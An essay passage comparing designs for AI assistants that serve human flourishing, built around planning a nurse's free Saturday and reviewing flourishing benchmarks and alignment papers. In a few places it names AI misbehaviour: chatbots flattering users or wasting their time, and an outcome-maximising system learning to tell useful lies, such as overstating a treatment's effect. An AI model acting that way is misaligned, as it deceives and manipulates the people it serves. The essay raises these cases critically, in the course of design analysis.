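The remedy is also risky. Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world government or even just a widely shared moral code, and that it could leave people free to experiment. But to subsidise play, it would have to decide what counts as play. If it used a partial measure to decide, there would be no rival country where people still played in the ways the measure missed.

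## Proposals for AI systems that serve human flourishing

A nurse has a free Saturday and asks an AI assistant to plan it. The assistant has access to her calendar, bank account and watch data, which show that she slept badly this week, owes £900 on a credit card and hasn't phoned her brother for a month. She also has a cheap electric keyboard, which she plays badly and enjoys.

What the assistant does about the keyboard depends on what its designers think about value. They could respond in four ways:

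| Design response | What it assumes about value | A likely plan for Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Measure more of welfare | Welfare has several parts, which designers can list and measure | A long sleep, a walk with her brother, an hour on her budget |
| Represent people's reasons | An activity matters because of what the person finds worth caring about in it | A question about why she likes the keyboard, then a day that suits her answer |
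| Protect some activities by rule | People shouldn't give up some goods for small gains in others | Errands in the morning and nothing after two o'clock |
| Leave them unmeasured and to the user | She is the best judge, or choosing freely is part of what makes the day good | A reminder that the card payment is due, and no plan unless she asks again |

### Longer lists of goods

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) scores how well chatbots' answers support a good life on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo (a technology company that serves churches), the AI firm Valkyrie Intelligence and the Bible publisher Biblica made the test.

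The first five come from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people seek for their own sake. He added financial stability as a means of sustaining the others. The test's makers then added faith, although VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a main part of it.

Play seems to pass both of VanderWeele's tests, since children everywhere play and do it for its own sake. But art, play and leisure don't appear in the seven dimensions, the sample questions or the scoring guide. The makers published only a sample of the questions, so others may mention music or games. An evening of cards could also earn credit under happiness or relationships, but only for what it contributed to them.

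The test has 1,229 questions. About 69 per cent have a right answer, and most of these come from existing exams. A correct answer about which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer counts towards a model's score for health, and one about what Kant thought morality requires counts towards its score for meaning. The other questions are requests for advice, such as how to tell whether you are isolating yourself too much. Only 4.5 per cent of the questions are about happiness.

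The scoring has four steps:

1. Each dimension gets an exam score, the percentage of right answers.
2. Language models posing as experts judge the advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions about it, which gives a score out of 100.
3. The judges also score advice from other dimensions when it touches on theirs, as when an answer about pensions suggests talking to your family.
4. The geometric mean of these three scores (multiply them and take the cube root) is the score for the dimension. The geometric mean of the seven dimensions is the model's overall score.

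Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 72, though newer models have long since overtaken it. The target was 90, which the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. The models averaged 60 overall, 81 on finances and 35 on faith.

The geometric mean is meant to keep good scores in some dimensions from hiding a bad score in another. A zero in any dimension would make the total zero, but the penalty for ordinary weaknesses is small. o3 scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else, and its total was 72, compared with 73 under a simple average. No method of averaging can protect a value that isn't scored.

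A high score also doesn't show that anyone's life went better. The test grades single answers, and finding out whether people who take the advice flourish would require a study lasting years.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a measure called *return on flourishing*, which divides the change in flourishing by the resources used to produce it. This is still evaluation by efficiency, with flourishing as the output. The paper calculates flourishing as a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Its introduction counts creativity as part of flourishing, but none of its sample indicators measures creativity, art, play or leisure. The nurse's choir would count as a community group, but playing her keyboard would count only if it improved something else, such as her sleep or mood.

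Suppose the assistant planned her Saturday by this ratio, with her time as the resource. It estimates that a two-hour walk with her brother would add 4 points to her flourishing and three hours at the keyboard would add 3, so the walk ranks higher, at 2 points an hour compared with 1. A ten-minute phone call worth half a point would rank above both, at 3 points an hour, even though it would add the least to her flourishing. Ruan and colleagues don't think the ratio is ready to serve as an AI system's goal, and they want safeguards against serious losses in any one dimension.

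Designers can add to these lists. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) expects to add, merge or revise domains as evidence comes in, so a later version could include leisure. That would reduce the neglect of leisure, but it might not make the advice any less bossy. In the scoring guide that Hilliard and colleagues use, an answer can earn 12 points for agreeing with a dimension's principles and another for strongly encouraging the user to act on them. None of the 25 questions asks whether the answer leaves the decision to the user. An answer such as "Do whatever you feel like" would probably score badly, even though it may be excellent advice for someone with a free Saturday.

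### Positive Alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want or as their values require. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare it with psychology when psychologists studied mental illness and paid little attention to happiness. The sixteen authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that preventing harm is only a minimum standard, since a chatbot can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time. They want developers to aim at flourishing as well, at every stage from choosing training data to checking what happens after release.

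To do this, they say, future research should turn flourishing into "machine-understandable metrics". They also hold that flourishing differs between people and cultures, and that no single reward signal can capture it. These claims are compatible if there are many metrics and each user decides which ones matter. But the assistant still has to recommend one plan on Saturday morning, so somebody must have decided how to weigh her sleep against time at her keyboard.

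Some of their proposed metrics would track changes in people's mood, loneliness, independence and skill over months. Such studies are slow, so they also suggest quicker signs, such as whether a user feels more competent or can do the task alone next time. An assistant judged by these signs would suit a nurse who wants to learn, because it would teach her the left-hand part instead of generating a recording. But if she only wants to mess about, it would turn her hobby into a course.

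Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that an assistant with a long memory could put a user's long-term projects ahead of her impulsive requests. That may help someone who keeps abandoning a novel she wants to finish. But a lot of play begins on impulse, and if the nurse suddenly wants to swim in the river, an assistant that remembers her piano goals may treat the swim as a distraction.

They address paternalism by distinguishing guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that someone else sets for her, and they leave open when an assistant may resist what she asks for. The distinction is useful, but a user who agrees to guidance in general may not have agreed to a particular piece of it. For example, someone who ticks a box marked "support my flourishing" hasn't consented to a lecture about swimming six months later.

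### An anthropological objection

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, doubts that designers should treat human values as targets at all. She finished the article before *Positive Alignment* appeared, but it directly challenges the call for metrics. She disputes the assumptions that people's behaviour reveals their values in a form we can quantify, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a suitable thing to optimise.

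One of her examples is a form of play, the Balinese cockfights that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz studied. A man might bet a large part of his annual income, at even odds, on a visibly outmatched bird. Bentham called gambling at such irrational stakes "deep play". Geertz concluded that the men cared less about the money than about backing their allies and saving face. A program with only a record of the bets would infer that the men were bad at gambling.

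She challenges the idea that numbers capture what matters with the example of eighteenth-century German foresters, who planted timber trees in neat rows and cleared away everything else. Timber production rose, but the soil deteriorated without the undergrowth, and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. The damage took generations to show. She also cites the physicist Norman Campbell, who held that we can truly measure only things that add up, as lengths do, and she says that beauty and love don't. This proves less than she suggests, because temperatures don't add up either (two baths at 40 degrees don't make one at 80), and measuring them is still useful.

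Her case against optimising is mixed. She says optimising assumes that more is always better, whereas courage, for example, is the right amount of boldness, not the most. A well-designed measure can allow for that by giving less credit for each extra hour, as in the example of the woman with sixteen waking hours.

A stronger argument, close to Elster's about by-products, is that some things change when people pursue them for a further purpose. "A friendship pursued for its social utility is no longer a friendship", she writes. This is a good reason for the nurse not to think about her loneliness score while she is with her brother, but it doesn't show that the assistant was wrong to suggest seeing him. The assistant does have less freedom to keep its aims to itself than a council funding a choir, because hiding them from the nurse would be manipulating her.

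Schmer-Galunder concludes that communities should have more say in how AI developers interpret their values, and that we should protect "what resists optimization". She says she is offering a change of direction, not a roadmap. Designers who agree with her still have to decide whether to protect something like a free afternoon with a rule or leave it alone.

### Asking why she plays

Geertz used the term *thick description* for an account that includes what an act means to the people involved. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use *thick models of value*, which would record why people care about things as well as what they choose. A list of the nurse's preferences would show that she picked the keyboard over a walk, but not whether she loves playing or is avoiding someone.

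They think written instructions such as "be helpful" are also too thin. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether giving them would help.

A thick model restricts what can count as a value. In a version by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", so getting rich wouldn't qualify. The method works roughly like this:

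1. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer. Someone who begins by quoting the Bible may turn out to care that the girl can talk to older people she trusts.
3. Participants judge whether a person would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in that situation.
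4. The researchers combine the judgements into a *moral graph* and use it to find the values that people consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but a fair process can still produce bad advice.

This approach comes closest to asking the nurse what she values for its own sake. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a user says she wants to live healthily, and the assistant checks whether she means vitality and the joy of moving about, or better test results. The assistant could likewise ask the nurse what she likes about the keyboard. If she said it was the only hour of the week when nobody needs her, the assistant would silence her phone and wouldn't suggest duets with her brother, even though duets would do well on a list that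 included relationships and skill.

This is less paternalistic than working from a designer's list, because the reasons are hers. But it favours people who can explain themselves. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions, and it is unclear which group bingo belongs to. If a pensioner says only that she likes bingo, the interviewer may record a taste, but record a value for a man who talks well about Bach.

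The "full stack" in the title includes companies and markets. A user's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" for the platform and then quarterly revenue for its investors. One proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains on behalf of thousands of customers and pays suppliers according to how much they contribute to those customers' lives, as the customers themselves understand it. A gym would earn more if its members stayed full of energy. But somebody would have to measure the contribution, and the gym's income would depend on the result, just as the choirmaster's grant depended on attendance. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

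### Keeping the afternoon free

A rule can protect time at the keyboard without anyone having to explain or measure its value. One such rule might be that the assistant never fills more than half of a free day, however useful it could make the other half.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give a good argument for strict rules, though they apply it to honesty and not to play. They want developers to align AI with people's aspirations instead of their average preferences, because people tend to reward flattery and errors they already believe. They therefore want developers to judge a system by outcomes, such as whether its business plan produced a business. But a system that maximised outcomes would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. If honesty were only one consideration among several, a good enough result could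 outweigh it. So they make competence the goal and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints on how the system pursues it.

A designer could protect play in the same way, but Kazeev and Phan give no support for doing so. Each of their constraints can be checked against an external benchmark, as accuracy can be checked against the facts, but no such benchmark shows how much anyone should play. They would presumably treat the balance between work and play as a legitimate trade-off, and they think AI should adapt to the user on such trade-offs. Judging by outcomes doesn't help much either, because they let the user's goal determine which outcome counts, and someone with a free Saturday may have no goal except to enjoy it.

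Their appeal to aspirations also puts leisure at a disadvantage. They cite passive scrolling and late-night videos as momentary choices that undermine what people say they value, while granting that researchers dispute how much harm social media does. They are probably right about a lot of scrolling, but people often aspire to more strenuous activities than the ones they choose in their free time. Someone who aspires to read more may also love lying on the sofa and not regret it afterwards.

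If designers impose a free afternoon on everyone, they are paternalistic towards a nurse who would rather work an extra shift and pay off her credit card. The paternalism mostly disappears if she sets the rule herself and can lift it. The rule may also do too little for her, because it keeps the time free without helping her use it, and if she is lonely, those four hours may be the worst part of her week.

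### Leaving it to her

An assistant that leaves leisure to the user is the least paternalistic of the four proposals. Its designers needn't agree on what play is or why it matters. They might think that users know best how to spend their free time, or that an afternoon the user chose is better than the same afternoon planned by someone else.

But if the assistant reminds her about her steps, budget and inbox, and has no target for the keyboard, the reminders will gradually take over her free time, for the same reason that an optimiser sacrifices whatever its score omits. Leaving play unmeasured protects it only if a rule also keeps the assistant from intruding on the time she wants for it.

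"It's up to you" can also be poor advice, because after years of long shifts the nurse may have forgotten what she enjoys. A friend without any theory of flourishing would remind her that she used to love singing.

The better assistant would probably borrow from several of these approaches. It would mention the card payment once, because missing it has real costs. It could ask about the keyboard if she wanted ideas, and it would keep out of any time she had reserved. None of this requires scoring her Saturday. Researchers could still survey some users every year or so to check that the assistant wasn't making them lonelier or busier, as the council could with its choirs.

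### If every day were Saturday

These designs all assume that the nurse has little free time and plenty of useful things to do. Nick Bostrom, who had earlier described how competition might eliminate play, considers the opposite case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines that technology has advanced about as far as it can, societies have solved their political problems, and machines do all useful work better than people. He asks what would still be worth doing.

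Bostrom points out that much leisure, like work, has practical uses that technology could take over. People run partly to stay fit, but in the world he imagines, a pill could keep them fit. They study partly to know things, but a machine might put the knowledge straight into their brains. They choose their own furniture because they know what they like, but a program could predict that better than they can. He calls the loss of jobs *shallow redundancy* and the loss of practical reasons for nearly everything *deep redundancy*. People could also alter their minds so that they never felt bored, but this wouldn't make their lives more interesting.

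He offers several answers, which build on each other:

- Pleasure would remain, and people could have far more of it than anyone has now.
- They could take that pleasure in things that deserve it, such as beauty or understanding. This is close to Moore's view of what is best in life.
- They could pursue *autotelic* activities, which are activities done for their own sake, so they needn't be passive.
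- They could give themselves artificial purposes by adopting goals that they have to reach by their own efforts, as players do in the games that fill Suits's utopia.
- They would still have ties to other people and to traditions, and some of these would call for things that only they could do.

The answer about autotelic activities is the most relevant to the choir, and we already have some evidence about it. People still join choirs and play chess, even though recordings have sounded better than most amateur choirs for about a century and computers have played better chess than the world champion since the late 1990s. This shows that many people's reasons for singing or playing chess still hold when something else does it better, though it doesn't prove that these activities are good for their own sake.

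Relationships help with the worry of Suits's utopians that nobody needed anything they did. If a woman wants her father to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't replace him. He sings because she wants him to, and she wants him to because he is her father. Parents put a child's drawing on the fridge for the same kind of reason, though it may look circular.

Some purposes would still disappear, as Hurka noted of Suits's utopia. A nurse who loved being needed on the ward would lose something that a choir or a game could not fully replace.

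Machines in Bostrom's world would also be better at planning. An assistant could presumably predict how the nurse would most enjoy spending her Saturday. She might still prefer to work it out herself, as some people spend the winter poring over maps for a walking holiday that a travel agent could book in ten minutes.
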